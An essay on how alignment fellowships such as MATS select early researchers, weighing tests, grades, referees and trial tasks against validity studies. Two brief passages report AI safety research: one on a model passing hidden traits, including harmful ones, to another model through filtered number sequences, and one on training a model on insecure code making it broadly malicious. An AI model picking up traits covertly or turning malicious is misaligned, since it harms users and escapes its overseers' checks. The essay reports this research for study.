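# How well early research talent can be identified in AI alignment and other fields without settled standards

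## What selectors in alignment are trying to predict

AI alignment is research on how to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values. Organisations in the field receive many more applicants than they accept, and most applicants have little research experience. The people who run training programmes and hire researchers have to guess from an application form, and perhaps a test or an interview, who will later do good research. They disagree about how to do this. Some trust tests and past record, some set a trial task, some rely on the judgement of experienced researchers, and some would admit many people and choose among them afterwards. Which approach is right depends a good deal on what they are trying to predict.

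### The field and its fellowships

Much of the daily work in alignment is experimental machine learning. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) lists the main kinds: training models on people's judgements of their answers, making them robust, working out what happens inside them (interpretability), and evaluating models already in use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes one example on its Alignment Science Blog. Its research fellows had a model that preferred owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a second model on those numbers. The second model acquired the preference, though the meaning of the numbers had nothing to do with owls. Harmful traits spread in the same way, even after the data was carefully filtered, but only when both models started from the same base model.

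The usual way into such work is a research fellowship, a short, full-time placement in which a newcomer carries out a project under an established researcher, called a mentor. MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) is one of the larger programmes. Its call for winter 2027 (MATS, 2026) offers twelve weeks in Berkeley or London, a stipend of $6,400 a month, housing, meals and travel, and up to $16,000 a month of computing for technical projects. The mentors come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and elsewhere. Applicants need no earlier experience in AI safety, and MATS's *Summer 2025* compares the application process to applying to PhD supervisors. Fellows can later apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months. Pivotal Research (2026) runs a smaller programme in London, where about 25 fellows spend nine weeks on a project and usually finish with a paper or a policy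 brief.

### Why people call the field preparadigmatic

The term goes back to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). A paradigm, in the narrower of Kuhn's two senses, is a past piece of research that a whole community takes as its model. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, a paradigm suggests new puzzles, suggests approaches to them, and is the standard for measuring the quality of a proposed solution. Before a field has a paradigm, rival schools argue over fundamentals.

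Kuhn's example is optics. Until the end of the seventeenth century, some scholars held that light was particles coming off bodies, others that it was a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and others that the eye sent something out. Each school treated the phenomena its own theory explained best as the most important. Newton then gave the first account that nearly everyone accepted, building partly on what the schools had found. So the members of those schools were scientists, some of them good ones, but they had no agreed way of judging each other's work.

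A preparadigmatic field is one whose members do not yet share problems, methods and standards for judging a result. Alignment fits this description fairly well. *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short note from Dovetail, a group that works on agent foundations (the theory of what an agent is and how it pursues goals), finds no generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods, but it does find agreement on a rough cluster of problems.

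Even the goal of alignment has several definitions. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) collects a number of them from the literature. Some authors want AI to follow human values, others the goals its designers intended, and others the social norms of the community that uses it. These can conflict, since a model that does exactly what its designers want may offend its users' norms. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that the goal is not well defined at all, because it presumes a stable and identifiable set of human values. Researchers are also uncertain about what counts as evidence in alignment and how to measure progress. Nora Ammann raised questions like these in a series of essays, and *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes rules to settle them.

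The difficulty probably varies across the field. If one applicant has made a known attack on a model fail more often and another has proposed a better definition of agency, only the first can measure the improvement, so a selector has no common scale for comparing them.

### How few get in

Żurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, draws on her own then-unpublished research to put the acceptance rate of many research fellowships below 3%. Pivotal Research gives similar figures of 1 to 5% for programmes of its kind and about 3% for itself. Żurek also expects 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to graduate in 2026, a large number for a small field.

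MATS accepted 33% of its applicants in summer 2022, the first time it took open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025. The 2025 rate was about 7% among people who completed every stage of the application. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026), 2,203 people applied for summer 2026 and 126 (5.7%) received offers. A language model screened the applications first, and 1,991 passed. A language model then scored applications against fixed rubrics, which cut the number to 804. Nearly two-thirds of the applicants had therefore left the process before any research stream, each led by one or more mentors, reviewed them. The streams invited 519 applicants to a work test or an interview and ranked 189, of whom 63 went on a waiting list.

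The chance of getting in somewhere is higher than these rates, because people apply to more than one place. SPAR, a less selective programme that people can join remotely and part-time, took 13% of those who applied to one or two of its projects in autumn 2025 and 33% of those who applied to six to ten.

Limited capacity does not fully explain the low acceptance rates. Żurek reports that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. Their selectors left places empty because they judged the next applicant not good enough. Employers also receive many applications. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a series of interviews mostly about roles outside research, cites one organisation that received 670 applications for a single post and an interviewee who said each CV gets 30 seconds.

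### Four things a selector might want to predict

In the same interviews, a recruiter said that organisations had asked them to screen candidates for "taste, judgment, and unique online presence", with no shared definition of any of these. A selection method needs to predict a more definite later outcome, which psychologists who study hiring call the criterion. Alignment has at least four possible criteria, and some take much longer to observe than others.

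The outcome that selectors can measure soonest is performance in the programme itself, usually through a mentor evaluation (the supervisor's rating of the fellow). This is available when the fellowship ends, which for MATS's winter 2027 cohort is seven months after applications close. Even that can be too late to help with the next intake. MATS (2026) analysed its selection data in May 2026 to design the autumn round, for which applications closed on June 7. The summer fellows had only just started, so it had to use ratings from earlier cohorts.

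Whether someone gets a job in the field can be observed within a few months, but whether they stay can take a few years. MATS reports, in figures that Żurek cites, that 80% of the alumni who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety and that 10% founded an organisation in it. But MATS's alumni survey is voluntary, and MATS (2026) warns that engaged and successful alumni are heavily over-represented in it. *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, which draws on more than 600 alumni profiles, does not establish how many are still in the field one, two or three years on. A job is also a slightly circular criterion. Employers know which fellowships are hard to get into, and if they hire partly for that reason, getting a job is not an independent test of the selectors' decision. A criterion that 80% of fellows meet also does little to distinguish good fellows from excellent ones.

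Publications are harder for a programme to influence by reputation alone. A first version of a paper may appear within months of the fellowship, but fellows who take an extension of up to a year may finish much later, and peer review and citations add more time. One to three years is a reasonable time to wait before assessing them. Publications also depend on more than a fellow's ability. A capable fellow on an unlucky project may publish nothing, and a weaker one may share the credit for a mentor's idea.

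Many people in the field care most about the rare important contribution, a result or an idea that changes what other researchers do. Such a contribution may take many years to recognise. Kuhn remarks that a field's absorption of a new theory is "seldom completed by a single man and never overnight". In a preparadigmatic field, recognition may also be delayed because the standard that would show a contribution to be important may not exist until later work has established it. Important contributions are also too rare for a single cohort to show which application scores predict them. If one fellow in a hundred makes such a contribution, a cohort of 120 yields about one case.

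Selectors therefore tend to check their methods against whichever results arrive first, and this choice matters because different criteria can lead to opposite conclusions. People who know MATS well have publicly disagreed about whether its fellows have improved over the years, though both sides could be right about the facts. Staff pointed to better job placements and higher scores on a coding test. A critic saw a steady decline in fellows' ability to explain why AI might threaten human survival.

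### What a modest prediction can and cannot do

Selectors usually judge a method by its validity, the correlation between its scores and their chosen criterion, from 0 (no prediction) to 1 (perfect prediction). Reliability, the degree to which repeated or independent measurements of the same thing agree, limits how high validity can be. If two mentors' ratings of the same fellows correlate at only 0.5, even a perfect test of the quality behind those ratings will correlate with one mentor's ratings at most at the square root of 0.5, about 0.71.

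The selection ratio is the share of applicants who get in. Range restriction is the narrower spread of scores among people already selected, which usually lowers the correlations measured among them.

Some of the alignment data are instead reported as an AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen member of one group scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. If the groups are accepted and rejected applicants, a high AUC shows that the score agrees with the selectors' decisions, but not whether those decisions were good.

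Suppose that 2,000 people apply for 100 places, a selection ratio of 5%, which is close to that of MATS in 2026. Test scores and later performance are both normally distributed, and the test has a validity of 0.3. If the programme takes the 100 highest scorers, their test scores will average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean of the pool. Multiplying this by the validity gives their average later performance, which is about 0.6 standard deviations above the mean. This is a useful gain, because the average accepted person would outperform about 73% of the applicants.

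But of the 100 applicants who would perform best (the true top 5%), only about 14 are among the 100 the programme accepts.

| Validity of the test | Average performance of those accepted (standard deviations above the pool) | Share of those accepted who belong to the true top 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a lottery) | 0 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 24% |
| 1 (perfect prediction) | 2.1 | 100% |

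The two results are consistent because the rejected group is much larger than the accepted one. Anyone in the true top 5% performs at least 1.64 standard deviations above the mean. Accepted applicants average 0.6 above it, so a typical one needs roughly one more standard deviation from everything the test did not measure. About one in seven has it. A rejected applicant's chance of being in the top 5% is much lower, around 4.5%, but 4.5% of the 1,900 rejected applicants is 86 people. So a method can raise a cohort's average and nearly triple the proportion of excellent people in it, yet still miss most excellent applicants because most applicants are rejected.

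The calculation assumes a bell curve for convenience, but research performance may well be more lopsided, with a few people responsible for much of what turns out to matter. In that case the 14% would stay the same, because it depends only on how applicants rank, but the 86 rejections would be a greater loss. A test with a validity of 0.3 is well worth having for a programme that wants sound work from each of its fellows. It is less useful to a programme that exists for the sake of rare contributions, because it would admit about four of the 20 applicants in the true top 1%.

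## The case for tests, grades and past record

Much of the appeal of choosing people by ability and past record is that selectors don't have to agree on what good alignment research is. A programme with 2,000 applicants can give them all the same mathematics test and see who solves the harder problems. It can also see who has better grades or has already finished a piece of research. If these strengths carry over from one kind of work to another, the lack of shared standards in alignment is less of an obstacle to selection than it looks.

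The American psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter did most to make this case for jobs in general. They based it on general mental ability, which is whatever tests of verbal, numerical and other reasoning measure in common. This ability changes little from one year to the next, so a test score remains informative for at least that long. An organisation can buy a ready-made test and give it to thousands of people. Ability should also help in nearly any job, because people have to learn every job, and it should help most in complex jobs, where people have more to learn and can rely less on routine.

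*Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria* (Salgado and Moscoso, 2019) pooled 630 samples of people who had taken the General Aptitude Test Battery, an American test of job-related abilities. General mental ability predicted supervisors' ratings, production records, work sample results, instructors' ratings and grades, and how well it predicted them depended on the complexity of the job. Research is among the most complex kinds of work, so on this argument ability should matter more there than in almost any other job.

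A past record, such as a degree or a finished paper, reflects years of behaviour, including persistence that a two-hour test cannot measure. Selectors get this record with the application form, so collecting it takes no extra work.

### How well the usual methods predict job performance

In 1998 Schmidt and Hunter summarized meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier ones) of most of the methods employers use to select people. Paul Sackett and three colleagues revised the estimates in 2022, and *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists both sets side by side. The estimates show how well each method predicts overall job performance, usually measured by a supervisor's rating. They are corrected for unreliable ratings and, where Sackett's group saw a sound basis for it, for range restriction (the narrower spread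 of scores among people who were hired).

| Method | Validity, Schmidt and Hunter (1998) | Validity, Sackett and colleagues (2022) | Range holding the middle 80% of validities (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 to 0.66 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.57 |
| Empirically keyed biodata | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 to 0.50 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 to 0.45 |
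| General mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 to 0.49 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 to 0.39 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 to 0.21 |

In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same job-related questions and the interviewer scores the answers on a fixed scale. Empirically keyed biodata is a questionnaire about the candidate's past, with each answer weighted by how well that answer predicted the performance of earlier employees.

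The revision lowered every figure here except the one for biodata, partly because of newer data and partly because Sackett and colleagues think the earlier corrections for range restriction were often much too large. Ability also fell from near the top to fifth, behind methods in which candidates do or describe something close to the job.

More recent studies show a still weaker link between cognitive ability and job performance. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023), a meta-analysis of studies from this century covering 153 samples and 40,740 people, found an average correlation of 0.16, or 0.22 after corrections. Schmidt and Hunter's figure for ability rests on studies that are now more than 50 years old, mostly of manufacturing jobs. One proposed explanation for the drop is that supervisors now also count teamwork and helpfulness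 as performance, and these are less related to ability than the quality and quantity of someone's output are.

If the programme in the earlier example selected on a test with a validity of 0.22, the people it accepted would perform about 0.45 standard deviations above the average applicant. Around 11% of them would truly be in the top 5%, compared with 5% under a lottery. That is a real gain for the cost of a test, but much smaller than the gain from a validity of 0.51.

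The figure of 0.22 may be too low for a research fellowship. Critics of the revised figures object that they ignore job complexity, and that a supervisor's rating may miss how much an employee knows. Ability has also long been a very strong predictor of performance in training and higher education, and a fellowship is partly training. It probably predicts what people can do at full effort better than what they do on an average day, so it may also predict performance better in a twelve-week placement. But when Sackett and colleagues wrote, nobody had applied the new corrections to the training results, so those may also turn out lower.

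The most defensible version of the view relies on several measures, not only ability. Sackett and colleagues estimate that six common measures together (ability, biodata, a structured interview, and tests of conscientiousness, integrity and situational judgement) reach a validity of 0.61, and that the other five reach 0.56 without ability. On the older estimates, leaving out ability lowered validity much more, from 0.66 to 0.46. At a validity of 0.56, about 28% of those accepted in the example would be in the true top 5%, so a selector who combines several measures can do considerably better than any single row of the table suggests. This estimate is for employees in general, though, and assumes that the selector can build all five measures properly.

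### Why the estimates vary so much between studies

The spread in the last column of the table matters as much as the averages. A structured interview has a mean validity of 0.42, but an organisation that adopts one could easily end up with 0.2 or 0.6. If it selects the top 5% of applicants, a validity of 0.2 gives a cohort 0.4 standard deviations above the pool, while 0.6 gives one 1.2 above it. In this century's studies of ability, the corrected validities have a standard deviation of 0.11, so the middle 80% lie between roughly 0.08 and 0.36.

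Some of this spread arises because one label covers different instruments. Researchers used to put all interviews in one category, but when they separated structured from unstructured interviews, they found that the structured ones were about twice as valid. Other categories may also combine instruments that differ in validity. Validity also depends on the quality of the instrument, especially when an organisation has to design its own. In assessment centres, where candidates work through several simulated tasks under observation, ratings were more valid when both psychologists and managers assessed candidates than when only one group did.

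The studies also differ in what they count as performance. Some use a single overall rating from supervisors who weren't told whether to include helpfulness or rule-breaking, and others average several ratings without listing them. Some test job applicants and later measure their performance, while others test current employees, who have less reason to try hard or to exaggerate. Finally, a trait such as agreeableness may matter more in a team than in solitary work.

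Sackett and colleagues advise employers to look at the low end of a method's range as well as its average, and to search for studies of jobs like their own. A cautious employer following the first rule might prefer biodata to a structured interview, because its average is slightly lower (0.38 against 0.42) but its low end is higher (0.26 against 0.18). The second rule is hard for an alignment programme to follow. The closest studies are of graduate students, who also do research and start with little experience.

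### Grades and the prestige of a university

Undergraduate grades predict success in graduate school, though how well depends on how success is measured. *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Predictive Validity of the Graduate Record Examinations* (Kuncel, Hezlett and Ones, 2001) combined 1,753 samples covering 82,659 graduate students. *Bias, Fairness, and Validity in Graduate Admissions* (Woo, LeBreton and colleagues, 2020) gives the main results for grades. After corrections, undergraduate grades correlated at 0.30 with graduate grades and 0.35 with faculty ratings, but only 0.12 with finishing the degree. Personal statements were weaker predictors, correlating at 0.13 with graduate grades and 0.09 with faculty ratings, and they added nothing to what test scores already predicted.

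First-year PhD grades seem to predict research careers better than admissions rankings do. *What Does Performance in Graduate School Predict?* (Athey, Katz and colleagues, 2007) covers 1,029 students who entered the five top-ranked American economics departments in the 1990s. About 20% of them got jobs at top-20 departments. Students whose first-year grades were 20 percentile ranks higher in both microeconomics and macroeconomics were 9.5 percentage points more likely to get such a job. The admissions committee's ranking of the same students predicted their first-year grades but not their jobs, even when it was the only variable in the model.

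This is good evidence that performance in demanding courses is related to later success, but it is hard to say why. The courses may teach things that researchers need, good grades may win the attention of professors who then help the student, or the grades may reflect ability and diligence. The grades also arrive a year after admission, too late for an admissions committee to use, and the analysis left much of what makes an economist successful unexplained. Athey and colleagues report an R-squared (roughly, the share of variation that a model explains) of 0.12 or less in every model of job placement.

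Among the same students, those who had been undergraduates at a prestigious university were much more likely to get a top-20 job, even when first-year grades were equal. *Subjective Evaluations and Stratification in Graduate Education* (Bai, Esche and colleagues, 2022) found a similar pattern in 6,320 applications to one leading economics programme. A degree from an Ivy League university or one of four comparable ones had a larger effect on getting a top academic job than either test scores or referees' opinions.

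But *The Search for Economics Talent* (Grove and Wu, 2007), which followed applicants for longer, found that the quality of their undergraduate university predicted neither who finished a PhD nor who published. It covered all 344 people who applied to a top-five economics programme in 1989, including those it rejected, and looked up what they had done 17 years later. Employers may value the university's name itself, which would make getting a job a circular measure of talent, as it is in alignment. Bai and colleagues point out that their data also fit a more favourable explanation, that elite universities have already selected able people and employers sensibly make use of that. The limited other research links prestige with higher research productivity, so Grove and Wu's result may not hold generally.

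### Research experience

The evidence for selecting researchers by their earlier research experience is surprisingly poor, given that it seems the most natural qualification. Miller, Crede and Sotola (2020), in *Should research experience be used for selection into graduate school*, pooled 18 samples with 3,525 students and correlated earlier research experience with four outcomes.

| Outcome in graduate school | Correlation with earlier research experience | Samples | Students |
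|---|---|---|---|
| Academic performance | 0.01 | 8 | 1,419 |
| Finishing the degree | 0.05 | 3 | 140 |
| Professional or practical performance | 0.06 | 4 | 1,120 |
| Publications | 0.11 | 7 | 1,094 |

The figure for finishing the degree is based on so few students that the true value could be −0.1 or 0.2. The figure for publications is more reliable and the most relevant here. If a programme accepted 5% of applicants and chose them by research experience alone, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that about 8% of those accepted were in the true top 5%, compared with 5% under random selection.

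Studies disagree on whether earlier research experience predicts success in graduate school. Bankston and McDowell, in *Can we anticipate graduate student success if we can't assess it?*, describe a study by Orion Weiner at the University of California, San Francisco, in which 30 faculty members named the best and worst students they could remember from two decades. The 31 best had significantly more years of earlier research than the 21 worst. Hall, O'Connell and Cook (2017), in *Predictors of Student Productivity in Biomedical Graduate School Applications*, followed all 280 students who entered a group of biomedical PhD programmes at the University of North Carolina between 2008 and 2010. They found no difference in earlier research experience between the students who published most and those who published nothing. The second study is larger and measures success by publications, which does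 not depend on memory. However, nearly all of its students had done substantial research before they applied, so it does not show whether some experience is better than none.

A third result may help reconcile these. Gilmore and colleagues (2015), in *The Relationship between Undergraduate Research Participation and Subsequent Research Performance of Early Career STEM Graduate Students*, assessed research skills directly rather than relying on self-reports. Students who had done undergraduate research performed better on every skill, and the length of the experience mattered most. Perhaps students with experience start ahead and the others catch up over the five or more years of a PhD. If so, experience should matter more in a twelve-week fellowship than the PhD results suggest, at least when fellows are judged by their mentor's evaluation at the end. It would still be a weak predictor of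 who will be the better researcher in five years.

Hall and Weiner both measured experience by time, which is a crude summary of what someone did in a laboratory. It doesn't distinguish an applicant who thought of an experiment and carried it out from one who washed glassware for the same period. The weak correlations are therefore a reason to ignore how long an applicant spent in a laboratory, but not much of a reason to ignore a good paper they wrote.

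### Letters of recommendation

A referee who has watched the applicant work can report on that difference. In a 2014 meta-analysis, Nathan Kuncel, Rachael Kochevar and Deniz Ones examined whether letters do convey it. NeoAcademic's summary, *Do Recommendation Letters Actually Tell Us Anything Useful?* (2014), reports that letters predicted later performance weakly and added little to test scores and grades. They did somewhat improve predictions of who would finish the degree, which probably depends more on motivation than on ability. Most of these estimates rest on only five or six studies.

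Recommendation letters seem to contain different information from tests. According to Woo and colleagues, letters correlate at just 0.14 with verbal test scores and 0.08 with quantitative ones. But referees often disagree about the same person, and most letters are favourable because applicants choose referees who like them.

At North Carolina, Hall and colleagues avoided the second problem by having each referee rate the applicant as well as write a letter. The five ratings ran from "exceptional" (scored 1) to "below average" (5). Among the 251 students with three such ratings, the 78 with the best averages later published an average of 1.9 first-author papers. Students who averaged 2 or worse published just over 1.1. Grades, test scores and half-hour interviews with faculty did not predict the number of papers.

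A gap of 0.8 papers is large when the average student published 1.45, and it is one of the more encouraging results for predicting research output. But the ratings did not predict who finished or how quickly. Students with three or more first-author papers had clearly better ratings than students who had only been co-authors, but their ratings did not differ significantly from those of students with no papers. All of these students had also passed a demanding selection process in which the committee had read the same letters.

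In economics, who writes a PhD applicant's recommendation letters predicts a good deal about how the applicant will do. Grove and Wu had the referees' names but not their letters. Applicants with a well-known research economist among their referees were 24 percentage points more likely to complete a PhD than applicants whose referees had published little of note recently. Among applicants who completed a PhD, those with a well-known referee were also 23 points more likely to publish at least one article. This could mean that famous economists agree to write for better students, or that knowing a famous economist is an advantage in itself.

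Bai and colleagues offer some support for the first explanation. Compared with referees who wrote only once, those who wrote for several applicants were on average more productive researchers and less inclined to give everyone top marks. Their ratings also followed applicants' test scores more closely. Among applicants who entered PhD programmes of equal rank, referees' opinions still predicted a job at a top-ten department, but test scores no longer did.

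This is hard to apply to alignment. The North Carolina referees had typically supervised the applicant's earlier research, but most applicants to alignment fellowships have no such supervisor to ask. Those who do may have worked with someone the selectors have never heard of. One benefit of early research experience may be that it gives the applicant an informed referee, even if the number of months spent on research predicts very little.

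### Early mathematical talent

The strongest evidence that ability matters in research comes from mathematics. The psychologists David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow have followed American children who, at about 13, did exceptionally well on the mathematics part of the SAT, a university entrance test. Even among children in the top 1%, the highest scorers later earned more doctorates and patents than the lowest. So differences in ability seem to matter even among people who already have a lot of it.

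Scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest between national teams of school students, also predict later research success. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, collected the scores of thousands of teenagers who took part between 1981 and 2000 and followed their careers. Marginal Revolution's *The Misallocation of International Math Talent* (2018) reports that each additional point raised the likelihood that a participant would later earn a doctorate in mathematics, be widely cited, or win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in the subject. A few hours of problem-solving therefore helped predict later success even among students whom their countries had already picked as their best young mathematicians.

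The outcome measured here is original research, including the rare contributions that many people in alignment care about most. The job studies relied on supervisors' ratings and did not measure this. The test was also cheap, and participants took it years before any of them had a research record. This would be the result to cite in an argument for a hard problem-solving test in alignment.

Agarwal and Gaule raise the possibility that doing well in the olympiad itself contributes to later success, by giving a teenager confidence or a place at a better university. To the extent that the olympiad predicts success for this reason, a fellowship's own entrance test of equal difficulty would predict it less well, because the test would lack the olympiad's prestige.

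In the same data, participants from low-income countries later produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations than participants from rich countries with equal scores. A publication record therefore reflects opportunity as well as talent. Comparing applicants by their papers would tend to underrate those from poorer countries, and a test would be fairer. Miller and colleagues raise a similar concern about research experience, which is harder to get for students who have little money, have children to look after, or attend a university that does not offer it.

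### From established occupations to alignment

Mathematicians have an unusually clear standard for results, since a proof is either correct or not. Economists' standards are less clear, but Bai and colleagues note that economists also share values about quality, and rely on this when they assume that the top departments rank applicants in similar ways. When a prominent economist calls a student exceptional, other economists know roughly what that means. In alignment, a student whom one researcher calls exceptional may have spent a year on a question that another thinks is pointless. The two would probably agree about the student's diligence and technical skill, so ratings could still convey those, but there is less reason to expect ratings to predict whose ideas will matter.

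The measure of success in the job studies is close to a mentor evaluation, so their results may carry over reasonably well to a programme that wants fellows to do sound work over a few months. But the methods at the top of the table mostly require things that beginners, or the field itself, do not have. Job knowledge tests and work samples require candidates to have already learned part of the job, and Sackett and colleagues say they are generally unsuitable where people learn the skills after being hired. This is less of an obstacle in experimental work, where many applicants can already write code and train a model, than in agent foundations, which has no agreed body of knowledge to test.

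A structured interview can be adapted to beginners by asking about situations outside the job, but Sackett and colleagues could not tell from the literature whether it then works as well. The design also starts from an analysis of what the job demands, and researchers with different views of alignment would list different demands. Biodata requires a large group of earlier entrants whose later performance is known. A programme with 120 fellows a year would need several cohorts, and would have to assume that the answers that predicted success in the first cohort still did so in the last.

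A general ability test can be used for every strand of alignment and every level of experience, but in recent studies of ordinary jobs, scores correlate only 0.22 with performance. The olympiad results suggest that a harder, more mathematical test could do better for theoretical work. They offer less support for using such a test to choose people who will design evaluations or decide which risks to study, because mathematics contests set the problem in advance, and much of the difficulty in a field without settled standards is finding the right problem.

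In Grove and Wu, quantitative test scores and prominent referees both predicted whether an economist would publish at all, but neither significantly predicted publication in one of the four leading journals. Only 31 of the 174 people with a PhD and a complete file published in one of those journals, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The admissions committee's ratings did predict publication in them. For PhD completion, a statistical model of the application file fitted the results slightly better than the committee's ratings did, and the two together fitted better than either alone. This suggests that the committee noticed something in the files that test scores and the names of referees left out.

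## The case for trial tasks

A test that gives every candidate the same problem leaves out the work of finding one, which is part of research. Supporters of trial tasks want selectors to give candidates some research to do and then judge the work. The strongest version of their view is that the best evidence of research ability is research done under observation. A published paper is weaker evidence, because a selector usually can't tell how much of it came from a supervisor. In a trial, candidates have similar time and resources, and the selector can see the false starts as well as the result.

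Trials also suit a field whose members disagree about what makes a good researcher. Selectors who use tests have to decide in advance which abilities matter, but those who use trials can look at the work itself. Although they still need a standard for judging the work, two researchers who disagree about which traits are essential might prefer the same piece of work.

### Signs and samples

In 1968 the psychologists Paul Wernimont and John Campbell distinguished two kinds of evidence about a job candidate. A sign is a measure of a trait that should matter for the job, such as an intelligence test or a personality questionnaire. A sample is a piece of the job itself, or something very like it. Using a sign requires a theory that links the trait to the work, while using a sample requires only the assumption that people will behave much as they have in similar circumstances. The more closely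 a test resembles the job, then, the better it should predict performance.

Work samples do fairly well in hiring studies, although their revised validity of 0.33 is barely above that of ability tests. University admissions allow a clearer comparison between the two. *Admission testing for higher education* (Niessen, Meijer and Tendeiro, 2018) followed 2,328 applicants to a psychology degree at a Dutch university over three years of admissions. Each applicant read two chapters of the textbook for the first course and then took a 45-minute exam on them. They also took a mathematics test and, in the first two years, an English test. Applicants had reason to try hard because they did not know beforehand that the university would have room for everyone. Since nobody was rejected, the study could also track how low scorers did, which is rare in research on selection.

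| Predictor | Correlation with first-year grades | Correlation with third-year grades |
|---|---|---|
| English test | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Mathematics test | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| School grades | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Exam on two textbook chapters | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Grade in the real first course | 0.76 | 0.73 |

These figures are corrected, and the third-year column covers only students who applied in 2013. The textbook exam predicted grades about twice as well as the mathematics test did. The mathematics test nearly matched the exam on statistics courses (0.47 against 0.51) but was much less predictive on courses in psychological theory (0.21 against 0.57), as one would expect from the sample argument.

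The last row is the best numerical argument for longer trials. The exam was a short version of the first course, and the course predicted later grades much better. In the earlier example of a programme that accepts 5% of its applicants, replacing a measure as valid as the exam with one as valid as the course would raise the share of accepted applicants who are truly in the top 5% from about 28% to about 45%. But the later grades came from the same kind of teaching and examining as the course, and no outcome in alignment resembles a fellowship task that closely. By the third year, school grades, which are a past record, also predicted better than the short exam.

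Samples can also predict performance poorly. Niessen and colleagues cite two similar tests for a medical school that correlated only about 0.2 with first-year grades, and neither test was very reliable. It is also unclear why samples work when they do. The usual explanation is that a realistic task draws on reasoning, diligence and study habits at once, but in a follow-up with 104 students, scores on the textbook exam were unrelated to cognitive ability.

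A trial also gives candidates information about the work. In an experiment by Booij and van Klaveren, described in the same paper, an economics and business programme randomly assigned applicants to either an interview or a day of sample teaching. Applicants in the sample-day group were less likely to enrol, and more of them passed the first year. Some probably learned from the day that they did not like the subject, which an interviewer could not have told them.

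### What trials of different lengths can show

Trials in alignment last from an hour or so to several months, and the length largely determines what a selector can learn.

| Length | Example | What the selector can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or two hours | Timed coding test | Fluency with familiar techniques | Choice of problem, persistence |
| A few hours | Take-home or work task | Reasoning and writing on a problem the selector chose | Whether the candidate would drop a bad idea |
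| 10 to 20 hours | Research task with a free choice of problem | Choice of a small problem, handling of early evidence | Response to a long failure, speed of learning |
| Two to five weeks | Training phase or paid trial | Changes of direction, some learning | Progress over months |
| Three months or more | Fellowship | Persistence, growth, finished work | Research without a mentor |

Results on short tests depend a lot on luck. Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, points out in *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023) that a candidate may have just solved a very similar coding problem, or may be nervous that day. Scott Emmons, then a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, told Chan that the centre had once rejected him for an internship. Emmons thought this was because he does not excel at solving problems on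 the spot. Researchers seldom have to do this, so a timed test can be a poor sample of research work even when its content is realistic.

A take-home task of a few hours removes some of the pressure. Pivotal gives shortlisted candidates a work task specific to the mentor they hope to join, after a short video interview and before a personal one. When the mentor sets the question, the answers are easy to compare, but the mentor doesn't learn whether the candidate would have come up with a good question.

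Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, lets applicants choose their own problem. His instructions for one MATS round, *I am looking for people who want to be supervised by me* (2025), ask them to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem. They then send a write-up and a summary, for which they get up to two more hours. Nanda wants them to form a hypothesis, gather evidence for and against it, and explain the result clearly. He looks for technical skill, scepticism and taste, by which he means choosing interesting problems and making good decisions along the way. An applicant whose first idea fails after six hours has to decide whether to repair it, abandon it or report the failure. Applicants rarely face that decision in a three-hour task.

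Trial tasks find people whom a CV would miss. Five of Nanda's eight fellows in one cohort had done almost no interpretability before, and by halfway through the programme some of them had helped explain why training a model to write insecure code can make it malicious in general. Almost all his recent fellows have published a conference paper as joint first author. This is encouraging, but Nanda calls the selection itself "super noisy", and nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done with the same mentor. He describes his main role as lending fellows his research taste, so the papers are partly evidence of his ability.

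A task of this length also takes up a lot of applicants' time. If all 2,203 people who applied to MATS for summer 2026 had spent 12 hours on one, they would have used about 26,000 hours, or 13 years of full-time work, for 126 offers. Large programmes therefore use quicker filters first, and a trial can't help anyone those filters have already rejected. Trials also favour people with free time. Nanda tries to make up for the time applicants spend by designing a task that teaches them something even if he rejects them.

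Nanda's next stage lasts five weeks. About 32 candidates receive a stipend, spend three weeks preparing part-time, and then work full-time in pairs on a two-week research sprint. About eight go on to a 12-week research phase, based mostly on the sprint. DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) announces the same five-week phase for the following round. Several years earlier, Nanda had hired an assistant after a paid two-week trial of ten hours a week, during which candidates also pursued an idea of their own. He now allows up to 20 hours, the length of that whole trial, for the application alone.

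Five weeks is long enough for a candidate to learn a technique, find that it doesn't help, and try something else. Working in pairs resembles real research but makes it harder to tell who had the good idea. Nanda also warns applicants that the competition is stressful. Most candidates do not get a place with him, but they often benefit anyway. In one cohort, five of those he did not take found other MATS mentors, and he helped eight to ten turn their sprint projects into papers. The median participant rated the phase as 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done.

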